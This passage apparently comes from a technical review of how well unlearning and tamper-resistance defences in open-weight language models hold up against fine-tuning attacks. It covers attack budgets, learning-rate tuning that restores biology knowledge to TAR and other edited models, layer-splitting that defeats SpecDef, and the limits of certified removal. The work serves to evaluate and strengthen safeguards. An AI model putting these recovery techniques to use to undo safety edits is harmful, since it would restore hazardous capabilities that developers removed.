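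A claim about attackers should report the worst case, because an attacker can try many settings and keep the most harmful result. Customers choose settings that suit their own work, so for a claim about them, a developer should test a realistic range of data and settings and report how often the knowledge returns. Even a low rate can matter for a popular model. If 1% of customers' fine-tuning runs restored the knowledge, a thousand runs would produce about ten models that have it, without any customer intending this.

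### Whiteout and the fifth secret

Ha and colleagues designed Whiteout for people who want a model to stop revealing their birthday, email address or home address. The developer fine-tunes the model on about ten sentences that give a false value, rather than trying to erase the true one. For a birthday, the sentences might all state that the person was born on 28 February 1971. The model then gives that date when asked about the person's birthday.

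To test whether relearning could undo this, they protected five secrets in each of three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. They assumed the attacker knew four of the secrets and fine-tuned each model until it answered every question about those four correctly. Then they asked for the fifth, using ten prompts and ten random seeds, and report that the true value never appeared.

The result covers an attacker who has the edited weights but not the original model, and who knows four of the five protected secrets. The attacker fine-tunes the edited model until it repeats those four, then looks for the fifth in its ordinary answers.

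Four secrets are very few to train on. A model can learn four people's details one by one without changing its answers about a fifth. Deeb and Roger used 628 facts, which gave fine-tuning a much better chance of undoing something common to all the edits. Whiteout also gives each person a separate false value, so its edits may have nothing in common for fine-tuning to undo. Ha and colleagues protected 500 birthdays in another experiment. A stronger test would fine-tune such a model on 400 of the true dates and check whether it can give the other 100.

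It also matters how the model learned the secrets. Of the 50 people in the study, 29 were invented, and Ha and colleagues taught the models these people's details by fine-tuning. They did the same for real people's email and home addresses when a model didn't already give them consistently. Deeb and Roger found that training on wrong answers resisted their attack when the facts were invented birthdays, but not when the knowledge came from pretraining. Whiteout also trains the model on wrong answers, so its success on details learned by fine-tuning may not carry over to details learned in pretraining.

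The sampling method could also have hidden a partial recovery. Ha and colleagues sampled only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 90%. If the false month had a probability of 95% and the true one 4%, the true month would never appear, however often somebody asked. In one protected model, before any attack, the probability of the true month had fallen from 99% to 0.14%, which is strong evidence that the edit initially worked. Measuring the same probability after the relearning attack would show whether the secret had begun to return.

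Whiteout also scored 0% against nine other attacks, but some of these were poorly matched to the defence. Two of them try to stop a model from refusing, and a Whiteout model doesn't refuse. In another, the attacker knew everything about the defence, including the exact false sentences and the learning rate, and trained the model to make those sentences less likely. This broke the model, which then answered questions about the secrets with gibberish, so the failure is weak evidence of what a better-chosen attack could recover. The failure of 4-bit rounding to recover anything is more informative, because rounding has undone many other edits.

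The original versions of the three models are public, so if one of them could already give a person's birthday, an attacker could get it by prompting that version. Whiteout offers more protection when the provider has never released the original weights, as with GPT-4o-mini. Ha and colleagues tested the edited GPT-4o-mini only with prompts.

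## How much computing the attacker is given

Developers often state an attacker's budget as a number of training steps, but the amount of text processed in a step varies widely. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models, each step processed up to about 33,000 tokens. In the attacks that Rosati and colleagues published in February 2026, each step processed six multiple-choice questions. If a question and its options take up 150 tokens, that is 900 tokens per step, so one of O'Brien and colleagues' steps could cover as much text as 36 of Rosati and colleagues' steps.

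The learning rate and the optimiser also matter. With Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. So 510 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 can move a weight by about 0.0005 in total, while 66 steps at 0.00001 can move it by about 0.0007. A developer who reports that a model resists 510 steps may therefore have tested it against a weaker attack than a developer who reports 66.

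### From steps to money

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the gradients. For a model with $P$ weights and an attack that uses $D$ tokens, the computation is

$$C \approx 6PD.$$

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens. At about six operations per weight per token, each full fine-tuning run took about $6 \times 6.9\times10^9 \times 3.05\times10^8 \approx 1.3\times10^{19}$ operations. LoRA needs closer to four operations per weight per token, because it doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen weights.

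The table compares one run of the attack with the pretraining of one model. The costs assume a rental price of $4 per processor-hour, a round figure chosen for illustration.

| Unit | Attack | Pretraining | Attack as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 131,130 | 7.6% |
| Tokens | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.055% |
| Operations | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10²² | 0.055% |
| Processor-hours | 34 (H200) | 15,632 (H100) | 0.22% |
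| Cost at $4 an hour | $136 | about $62,500 | 0.22% |

The attack processed about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining. It looks like a substantial fraction of pretraining when measured in steps, but each pretraining step processed 128 times as much text. The attack also took about four times as many processor-hours per token as pretraining, although the chips used for each do arithmetic at similar speeds. A better-organised attacker could probably use fewer processor-hours.

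Even at $10 an hour, the run would cost $340, so many private individuals could afford the attack that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

### Tuning is part of the budget

An attacker also has to find settings that work. In their February attacks, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned edited Llama models at several learning rates. They stopped each run when the model passed 60% on the held-out WMDP-Bio questions, when its general language ability collapsed, or after 510 steps. The table shows the average number of steps over three runs. Where no run reached 60%, it gives the final accuracy in brackets. ELM is another unlearning method, and NPO-SAM combines NPO with SAM.

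| Model | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Llama | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | over 510 (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | over 510 (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO-SAM | over 510 (45.6%) | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| Gradient difference | over 510 (44.4%) | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | over 510 (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

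At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model gained less than two points in 510 steps, and a tester who tried only that rate could have reported almost complete resistance. At ten times that rate, the model passed 60% in about 66 steps. The highest rate wasn't the fastest for NPO-SAM, so a tester has to try several rates, not just the largest one that keeps training stable.

The average of 223 steps for gradient difference is misleading. Its reported spread of 248 is consistent with two runs that passed 60% at around step 80 and a third that never did and was counted as 510. For an attacker who can try again, the relevant number is closer to 80.

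The effect is even larger for refusals. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a RepNoise model on harmful questions and answers. After 2,597 steps at the lowest learning rate, a classifier judged only 10% of the model's answers harmful. At the highest rate, the share passed 60% after an average of 63 steps.

Changing the optimiser can also make a model look more resistant to attack. With AdamW, a common version of Adam, the ELM model reached 60% within a few dozen steps at most of the learning rates tested. With Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of an update across different directions, it took 316 steps at the best of three rates and failed to reach 60% in 765 steps at the other two. Glarou and Jaggi attack each model with the optimiser used to pretrain it, because a mismatch weakens fine-tuning. Their own models, which they pretrained with Muon, resisted AdamW for longer. No single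 optimiser is therefore the strongest against every model.

The failed runs belong in the attacker's computing budget, but they may add very little. Suppose an attacker tries five learning rates for 100 steps each, with six questions per step and 150 tokens per question. That makes 450,000 tokens, or about $2\times10^{16}$ operations on a model with 8 billion weights. At the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' attack, one H200 would finish the whole search in about four minutes, not counting the time to load and test the model. Once somebody publishes the best settings, later attackers don't have to search. For a model that anyone can download, it is safer to assume the attacker already knows those settings.

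Testers also need to show that they searched widely enough. For every model, Glarou and Jaggi checked that the learning rates just below and just above the one they chose were slower or failed, so the edge of their search range did not determine the result. Hossain and colleagues let the learning rate vary a thousandfold in TamperBench's 40 trials per attack, but every fine-tuning attack used 1,350 training examples, so they did not test whether more data would help. O'Brien and colleagues used a great deal of text but only one learning rate, 0.00002, for all four runs.

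### Budgets in published tests

In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues compare the largest budgets researchers have used when trying to restore biology knowledge to models with at least a billion weights. The table shows some of their figures, including those for a 2024 test by Łucki and colleagues, and adds the February attacks and a more recent test of LOCUS. This method, described in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026), edits only the parts of a network that contribute most to an unwanted capability.

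| Test | Distinct examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Batch × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Das and Roy | 100 | 16 | 100 | 1,600 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Rosati and colleagues, February | 1,020 | 6 | 510 | 3,060 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
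| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The last column is an upper limit on the number of examples processed, counting repeats, because the largest batch and the longest run may come from different experiments. For Das and Roy, it assumes their default batch size.

The number of training steps is not enough to compare the computing used in two tests, because the number of examples per step can differ. Łucki and colleagues ran 3,000 steps with one example each, so they processed at most 3,000 examples, while Tamirisa and colleagues processed up to 64,000 in 500 steps. The length of the examples also matters, and it ranged from short questions to long passages from research papers.

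A larger budget does not guarantee a stronger attack. Tamirisa and colleagues' attacks left TAR's average biology score at about 35%, while Rosati and colleagues raised a TAR model's score above 60% with about 400 questions, though those questions came from the test itself. O'Brien and colleagues warn that their figures show how long researchers ran their attacks, which may be much longer than the attacks needed to succeed.

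Commercial developers rarely publish details of fine-tuning attacks on their models. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning attacks before release. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the paper on those attacks describes extensive fine-tuning but omits the number of examples, the batch size and the number of steps. Outsiders therefore can't work out how large an attack the results cover.

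### When the test ends too soon

Das and Roy edited Qwen3-8B in different ways, then fine-tuned the edited models with LoRA on 100 biology questions. The original model scored 64.8% on WMDP-Bio. The table compares LOCUS with gradient ascent applied to the whole network.

| Edit | Step 0 | Step 10 | Step 25 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
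| LOCUS | 37.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 51.2% | 58.4% |

If recovery means reaching 60%, the gradient-ascent model recovered within 25 steps and the LOCUS model did not recover in the 100-step test, so its recovery time is more than 100 steps. Recording that time as infinite, or entering it as 100 in an average, would be wrong.

Between steps 50 and 100, the gap between the LOCUS model's score and the original score shrank from 13.6 points to 6.4. If it kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, the model would pass 60% at about step 120. This extrapolation could be wrong, but the score was still rising too fast at step 100 to suggest that the model would resist the attack for 1,000 steps. Das and Roy conclude that LOCUS delays recovery and does not establish irreversible deletion. They used only one learning rate, so a tuned attack might have been faster.

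A flat curve is harder to interpret. TAR's accuracy stayed nearly flat for 510 steps at the lowest learning rate but recovered quickly at higher ones. Running the same attack on a model without the safeguard is a useful check, but it would not have revealed TAR's weakness at the lowest rate, where the unedited Llama model passed 60% in 93 steps. A tester who used only that rate would have seen the attack work on Llama and fail on TAR, and could easily have credited TAR with far more resistance than it had.

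Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a score that uses the whole curve. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps and test it every 100. "Safety" is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, and "capability" is its average accuracy on three general tests. Their tamper resistance integral adds up the product of the two over the attack:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\times\text{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

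The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they appear to be averages over the run rather than totals. Suppose the product starts at 0.45 and ends at 0.20 for two models. If the first model's product stays at 0.45 until step 400 and then drops to 0.20, its average is 0.40. If the second model's product drops at step 50, its average is about 0.23. A tester who measured only the start and the end would consider the two models equally resistant.

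Multiplying safety and capability at each moment also prevents a model from raising its score by being safe at one time and capable at another. TAR came last of 11 models for this reason, with a score of 0.145. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. The safety figure means it answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was probably often failing to give a usable answer.

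The integral is less suitable for judging whether a change is irreversible. An undefended model whose safety stays at 0.5 and capability at 0.8 would score 0.40, the same as the model that resisted the attack for 400 steps, even though the undefended model's hazardous knowledge was available from the start. In Dahlgren and Muhamed's ranking, ordinary versions of Phi-3 and Qwen3 ranked above every model with an added defence. The best defended model scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama model of a slightly different version scored 0.316, a difference too small to mean much with 100 questions per test.

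A defender therefore still needs to report when the model crossed the threshold. The intermediate tests are also valuable because a single test at the end can miss the point at which the model was most useful to an attacker. Dahlgren and Muhamed saw some models deteriorate and then partly recover during an attack.

### Where to set the limit

A developer can choose the attacker's budget by deciding which attackers the safeguard should stop. At $4 per processor-hour, an individual with $1,000 could rent 250 hours, enough for seven runs of O'Brien and colleagues' attack. A criminal group or a company could afford much more. Rosati and colleagues conclude that even forcing attackers to spend a substantial training budget would deter only those with little skill or money, and would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons.

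The budget can also be set as a share of the cost of acquiring the capability from scratch, so that the limit grows with the model. One percent of the processor-hours used for pretraining would cost about $625 for O'Brien and colleagues' model and $84,000 for gpt-oss-120b, at the same assumed price. A budget larger than the full cost of pretraining has little practical meaning, since the attacker could train a new model instead. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford to do that. For a model that costs about $62,500 to pretrain, this excludes many companies as well as governments.

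But pretraining is often the wrong comparison, because attackers can start from another public model. O'Brien and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which anyone can download, and it scored 72.4% on WMDP-Bio, well above the score of their own unfiltered model. An attacker who wanted this level of biology knowledge would have no reason to attack the filtered model, however little computing that took.

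If no such model is available, the cheapest alternative may be to teach the missing subject to a model that never learned it. Glarou and Jaggi make this kind of comparison by dividing the number of fine-tuning tokens a defended model needs by the number a model trained on filtered data needs. The ratio measures how much protection a defence adds to filtering. To judge whether the protection is enough, a developer also has to convert the tokens into money and consider who could pay.

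### Budgets age

A limit that is expensive today may be cheap in a few years. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that developers need about a sixth as much computation each year to reach the same general capability. If recovery attacks became cheaper at that rate, a safeguard that cost $M$ times as much to break as an attacker could afford would last

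$$t = \frac{\ln M}{\ln 6}$$

years. A thousandfold margin would last about 3.9 years, and a twentyfold margin about 1.7. With a twofold improvement each year, the thousandfold margin would last ten years.

The assumption that attacks improve at the same rate as training is doubtful. Much of the progress in training may come from better model designs and pretraining data, which don't help someone attack a model with fixed design and weights. But attackers can benefit from better optimisers, automatic tuning and training material written by newer models. Falling hardware prices would also reduce their costs, and a larger income would let them buy more computing.

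Attacks can also improve suddenly. Raising the learning rate cut the number of steps needed to restore TAR's biology score from more than 510 to 66, at least a 7.7-fold reduction. At a rate of sixfold a year, that is more than a year of progress from changing one setting. The formula is therefore better for showing how quickly a margin could disappear than for predicting when it will.

A ratio between two recovery times may stay valid longer than a budget in money. Suppose it costs $10,000 to restore a capability to an edited model and $20,000 to teach it to a model that never had it. If both costs fall to a sixth, to about $1,700 and $3,300, restoring the capability still costs half as much as teaching it, but many more people can afford to do it. Developers who state a budget in money should therefore give the date of the estimate and repeat the test as attacks improve.

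## Whether a proof could replace testing

A proof could cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, which no test can do. It would provide a certificate, which is a lower bound on recovery time that holds for every attack in a stated family.

A certificate is easy to find for the single-weight model used earlier to illustrate recovery time. That model takes 22 updates to recover at a learning rate of 0.1, and the formula for its loss shows that no lower rate is faster. This certifies that recovery takes at least 22 updates at every rate up to 0.1, without testing each one. If the family also includes a learning rate of 1, the model can recover in a single update, so the certificate does not hold for the whole family.

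Nobody can work out the loss of a large model after each update in this way. Rosati and colleagues therefore define a certificate through some property $s(\theta)$ of the released weights that a defender could measure or prove:

$$B\big(s(\theta)\big) \le \tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) \quad \text{for every model in a stated class.}$$

A proof would need to rely on a property of the weights that forces recovery to be slow, and such a property is difficult to find. It might be the amount of information left about a subject, or the shape of the loss around the weights.

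### Removing the information

If an edit removed every trace of a subject from a model, an attacker would have to teach the subject from the beginning, which would probably take a long time. A proof that the information was gone might therefore seem to certify that recovery would be slow.

In October 2026 Rosati and colleagues refuted this argument with a very small example. The input $X$ is either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and the correct label is $X$ itself. The model has one weight, $a$, and outputs $aX$. At $a=0$ it outputs 0 whatever the input, so its output contains no information about the label. Because $X^2=1$, the loss is

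$$L(a) = \tfrac12(a-1)^2.$$

The gradient at $a=0$ is −1, so one update with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1, where the model is always right.

The same example applies to filtered training data. Suppose the model has other weights for a useful task, and the developer trains only those, on harmless data. The weight $a$ stays at 0, so the released weights contain no information about the harmful data either. An attacker can still restore the harmful ability in one update without affecting the useful task. A certificate based only on the amount of information would have to hold for this model too, so it could never guarantee that restoring the ability takes more than one update.

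Recovery is fast here because the input already contains everything the task needs, and the model only has to pass it to the output. Mutual information measures what a model reveals at its current weights, but the speed of recovery depends on how its outputs change when the weights change.

A second example separates the two more clearly. The model now outputs $abX$, where $a$ and $b$ are its weights, and is trained towards the same label. The gradients are $b(ab-1)$ for $a$ and $a(ab-1)$ for $b$. If the developer releases the model at $a=0$ and $b=1$, the gradients are −1 and 0, and one update with a learning rate of 1 again gives a perfect model. If the developer releases it at $a=b=0$, both gradients are zero and gradient descent never changes the weights. Only the first release can recover through gradient descent, even though both have identical outputs and contain equally little information.

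However, an attacker who has the weights can avoid that infinite recovery time by changing $b$ from 0 to 1 by hand. This leaves the output at 0 and makes the model as easy to train as the first one. The certificate for $a=b=0$ is therefore valid only if the family excludes attackers who alter a weight before training.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) tries to block harmful gradients in a real language model. It acknowledges that the safeguard fails once some harmful examples escape the block and produce gradients. In a test of whether the block survives harmless fine-tuning, the threshold let 5% of harmful examples through at the start.

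Rosati and colleagues also built a larger model with exactly zero information. They froze Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, and added a small component to sort news articles into four topics. This component multiplies the model's activations by a fixed matrix, scaled by a number $s$, and then by a trainable matrix set to zero. Whatever the value of $s$, the released model gives every article the same answer. They then trained the second matrix with a learning rate of 0.1. The table shows the median number of updates needed to reach 70% accuracy in five runs, and the learning rate that would have produced the same run at $s=1$.

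| Scale $s$ | Updates to 70% | Equivalent learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.125 | 11 | 0.0016 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 0.00025 |
| 0.02 | 306 | 0.00004 |
| 0.015 | over 500 | 0.0000225 |

Scaling by $s$ has exactly the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $s^2$, so an attacker could cancel it by raising the learning rate from 0.1 to about 444. That rate would be far too high for most models, but it is the right one here. A tester who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that the model was highly resistant.

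The connection between information and recovery also fails in the other direction. Suppose a model outputs its single weight, which starts at 0 and is trained with a learning rate of 0.5. One example has a secret label of −1 or +1, and all the others have the label 0. If the secret example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If ten other examples follow it, the weight shrinks to about 0.0005 or −0.0005. In both cases, the weight's sign fully reveals the secret label.

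An attacker who trains on the secret with a learning rate of 0.1 needs 16 updates for the first model and 22 for the second to reduce the loss to 0.005. A model that was never trained on the secret also needs 22. Recovery time therefore cannot distinguish the second model, which still contains the whole secret, from one that contains none of it.

### The BERT-Tiny experiment

Rosati and colleagues tested whether rescaling matters after an actual edit, using BERT-Tiny, the small news classifier. They trained the model to make its activations on world and business news resemble randomly chosen activations from sport and technology news, and to keep sorting sport and technology news correctly. The usable information that a simple decoder could extract from the last layer fell from 0.457 to 0.115, slightly below the 0.140 for a network with random weights.

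Multiplying one edited copy's query weights by 32 and dividing its key weights by 32 cut its recovery from 280 updates to 25. The rescaling did not change the copy's outputs or the activations given to the decoder. Both versions were trained on the same examples in the same order, with the same three learning rates to choose from, so a difference in information cannot explain the faster recovery.

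The experiment compares only two versions of a single edited copy. Both did best at the highest of the three learning rates, so a still higher rate might have sped up the original version and narrowed the gap. Rosati and colleagues also say that the comparison neither shows that the edit removed all the information nor identifies every reason the edited model was slow to begin with.

The theorems rule out information alone as a certificate, but unlearning and filtering may still slow an attack in practice. A valid certificate would have to prove a limit on how much progress an attack can make at every point along its path. Measuring the released weights can't establish that limit by itself, because the way a network responds to training changes as it trains.

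Proving that information is gone would still be useful, mainly for private details. The inequality that supports Deeb and Roger's test implies that a model whose weights add nothing about a set of facts can learn them only from the attacker's data. Suppose an edit removes 500 random birthdays. If every day of the year is equally likely, each birthday contains $\log_2 365 \approx 8.5$ bits, so the attacker must supply about 4,256 bits, or 532 bytes. A model might learn that quickly, but the attacker cannot supply the birthdays if nobody else has them. Proof of removal would be much less useful for biology published in journals, because the attacker could train the model on it again.

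### Slowing the training down

Another approach accepts that the attacker can teach the model and tries to make training very slow. In February 2026 Rosati and colleagues considered several ways to do this. A defender could try to put the weights at a point where no small change reduces the loss, but such points are rare in large networks and hard to find. Moving the weights far from useful values has not worked well either. The remaining option was to use the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move.

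High curvature forces an attacker to take small steps. If the loss along one direction is $\tfrac12 L w^2$, where $L$ is the curvature, an update with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta L$. When $\eta$ is greater than $2/L$, each update overshoots by more than the last and $w$ grows without limit. With a curvature of 1,000,000, the learning rate must stay below 0.000002. The same rate applies to all the other directions, so along one with a curvature of 1, each update removes less than 0.0002% of the error, and halving the error takes about 350,000 updates.

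Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, raises the curvature of the loss without changing what the model does. Each weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and its singular values are the amounts of stretching. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a large number $\alpha$, then inserts layers that shrink the result by the same amount. This takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the highest curvature that grows with the largest singular value, so the defender can make the curvature as high as they like by increasing $\alpha$.

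They tested SpecDef on the Llama model that had unlearned biology with ELM. Without SpecDef, that model's score on WMDP-Bio had risen above 60% within about 120 steps at every learning rate. With $\alpha=10{,}000$, every run broke the model within about 20 steps and left its score near 20%. Before any attack, even an $\alpha$ of one billion changed the scores on general tests by no more than one point.

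Smaller multipliers could speed up an attack. At the lowest learning rate, fine-tuning on harmful answers took 293 steps to make 60% of an undefended model's answers harmful. With $\alpha=1{,}000$, an average of 67% of answers were harmful after about 33 steps, although at least one of the three runs broke the model. The optimiser Muon took 316 steps to restore the biology score without SpecDef and an average of 140 with $\alpha=1{,}000$. SpecDef can make gradients much larger, which helps an attacker as long as training stays stable.

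This is a reason for caution about what the theory proves. For a convex loss, the best general method based on gradients is certain to bring the loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum after

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

updates, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_*$ the best set of weights. A hundredfold increase in $L$ makes $k$ about ten times as large. But $k$ is a number of updates that is always enough, so, like Tran and Woo's limit on the delay, it can't serve as the lower limit that a certificate needs.

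### How an informed attacker responds

Rosati and colleagues themselves prove that SpecDef can't stop an attacker who understands it. Stretching by a factor of $M$ has the same effect as stretching $k$ times by $M^{1/k}$. An attacker can therefore replace each heavily stretched layer with $k$ milder ones, which leaves the model's outputs alone and makes it trainable again. For a network with $n$ layers this adds at most $(k-1)n$ layers, so the cost grows in proportion to $k$. To bring the stretching in each layer down to a tolerable level $m$, the attacker needs

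$$k = \frac{\ln M}{\ln m}.$$

If $m$ is 100, a stretch of 10,000 requires two layers in place of one, and a stretch of 100 million requires four. The defender has to multiply $\alpha$ by 10,000 to make the attacker add two more layers.

The table shows how many steps an attack with up to three added layers took to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio after one layer of the Llama model was defended.

| Layers added | No SpecDef | $\alpha=10^5$ | $\alpha=10^6$ | $\alpha=10^9$ |
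|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | model broke | model broke | model broke |
| 1 | 80 | 130 | model broke | model broke |
| 2 | 30 | 80 | 100 | model broke |
| 3 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

An attacker needs more compute when every layer is defended. On SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, undoing the defence required training a model about four times as large at $\alpha=100{,}000$ and about ten times as large at $\alpha=10$ million. The second attack needed 9.3 gigabytes of memory and 7.5 seconds per step, which is well within the reach of someone with a gaming computer. This may be unnecessary against SpecDef itself, since Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could merge the inserted layers back into their neighbours.

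The theorem applies to any method that slows training by increasing the singular values of the weights. The paper also proves that, under fairly general assumptions, no other change to a network that preserves its outputs can raise the curvature without limit. It concludes that controlling the speed of training cannot guarantee protection against a deliberate attacker. This does not rule out a modest slowdown by other means, or the delay from having to teach a model many facts.

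SpecDef could still provide safety in the narrower sense, where nobody is trying to defeat it. A customer who fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose will not add layers to get round a defence. But SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, including the customer's, so it suits only developers who don't want anyone to adapt their model.

The obvious improvement is to raise the curvature only for harmful data. *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*, by Rosati and several co-authors, addressed this in July 2026. Their October paper describes the guarantees in this line of work as holding "under specified attack assumptions", so a claim based on these guarantees has to list those assumptions in its threat model.

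Estimating the curvature of a large model takes a lot of computation. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* uses an estimate that requires less, and also tries to place the model on a plateau, where the loss is nearly flat and gradients are small. Releasing $abX$ at $a=b=0$ places it on an extreme plateau, which an attacker could leave by changing one number. A plateau in a large network may be harder to leave, but its flatness at release does not prove that.

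### Matching a model that never had the data

A developer could try to prove that the edited model is practically the same as one never trained on the data, instead of limiting what an attack can do. Every attack would then work about equally well on both models. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) made this idea precise in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*.

Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training data, $x$ the record to remove and $M$ the removal procedure. Training and removal both involve chance, so each produces a distribution over possible weights. Removal is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified if, for every set $T$ of possible weights,

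$$\Pr[M(A(D),D,x)\in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus x)\in T]+\delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how far the two probabilities can differ as a ratio, and $\delta$ allows a small additional difference. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0$ this is exact unlearning. The definition comes from differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing any one record should barely change the distribution of trained models. If training already satisfies that condition, removal requires no edit.

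Even if an edit brings a model's weights close to those of a model retrained without a particular record, the weights can still reveal that the record was used. Guo and colleagues give the example of a simple model with a separate weight for each training record, where the weight is zero if the record was absent. If an edit reduces one of these weights to 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the record was there. Certified methods add random noise to hide what is left.

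The guarantee about attacks takes only a few lines to derive. Choose any attack and any definition of success, such as reaching 60% on a test within 1,000 updates. Fix the attack's random choices, such as the order of its data, and call them $r$. Starting from some sets of weights, the attack will succeed. Let $T_r$ be the collection of all of them. The definition applies to every collection of weights, so it applies to this one:

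$$\Pr[\text{edited}\in T_r] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained}\in T_r]+\delta.$$

Averaging over the random choices gives

$$\Pr[\text{attack succeeds on edited}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{attack succeeds on retrained}]+\delta.$$

Suppose $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$, and an attack succeeds on 1% of retrained models. It can then succeed on at most $2.718\times 1\% + 0.001\%$, or about 2.72%, of edited models. If it succeeds on 40% of retrained models, the same formula gives 109%, which is no limit. Applying the exchanged inequality to failures gives a tighter limit. The attack fails on 60% of retrained models, so it must fail on at least $60\%/2.718$, or about 22%, of edited models and can succeed on at most 78%.

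The derivation doesn't depend on how the attack works, so it covers fine-tuning at any learning rate, rescaling, added layers, probes and methods not yet invented, however much computing power the attacker has. It even covers an attacker who has the removed record, but not one who also has the original weights, because the definition concerns only what an attacker can learn from the edited weights. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) considers an adversary who knows more than the standard definition assumes, and reports that two certified methods keep their guarantees against it.

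### Why the guarantee is only relative

The limit on the edited model depends on how often the attack succeeds on the retrained one, which the definition does not restrict. The model that outputs $aX$ shows how weak the resulting guarantee may be. If the developer retrains it without the harmful data, $a$ stays at 0. An edit that sets $a$ to exactly 0 is then perfectly certified, yet the harmful ability comes back in one update. The certificate correctly guarantees that the edited model is as hard to attack as the retrained one, but both are trivial to attack.

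A proof that the edit leaves an attacker with little or no head start could replace the comparison with a never-trained model, but researchers would still have to test how quickly the never-trained model learns.

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes a similar criticism about how models behave before any attack. A model retrained without some of its data may still infer the removed content from the rest. For example, language models that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels could still infer a lot about the stories from sources such as Wikipedia. This kind of unlearning also has no data to remove when a model misbehaves but none of its training data is at fault.

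The guarantee also covers only the records that the developer lists. Guo and colleagues define it for a single record, but removing a subject might mean removing thousands. Under differential privacy, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for one record becomes $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ records, so a limit of 1 for a thousand records requires 0.001 for each. The guarantee becomes meaningless when $\varepsilon$ is large. At $\varepsilon=50$, the definition allows an attack to succeed about $5\times10^{21}$ times as often on the edited model as on a model trained without the records.

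Some later definitions are also weaker because they compare the edited model with the output of any reference procedure that never uses the removed data, not just ordinary retraining. Setting every weight to zero then counts as perfect unlearning, because the reference procedure can do the same. A developer who cites a certificate should therefore report the model's utility too.

### How far the proofs reach

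Guo and colleagues proved their guarantee for linear models with a convex loss, which have a single best set of weights. Their method estimates how far that best set moves when a record is removed from the training data and shifts the weights to match. Noise added during the original training hides the remaining error. The calculation uses a table of the loss's curvature for every pair of weights, which would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries for a model with 8 billion weights. Neural networks also have a non-convex loss, with no single best set of weights, and Zhang and colleagues call this non-convexity a key barrier to certified unlearning.

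In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) present an unlearning method that requires no assumptions about the loss. They shrink the original weights if they are too large, then fine-tune on the retain set while limiting the size of each gradient and adding random noise. After enough noisy steps, models originally trained with and without the removed data are nearly indistinguishable. Ordinary fine-tuning then restores lost performance.

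Researchers removed a random tenth of the training data from image classifiers, with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$. The networks had about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. The larger one regained 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data and 50% after 23, while retraining from scratch took 18 and 30 passes. In a more realistic test, they froze a larger network trained on public pictures and unlearned only from a small part added on top. On pictures in 100 classes, this took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, only two fewer than retraining.

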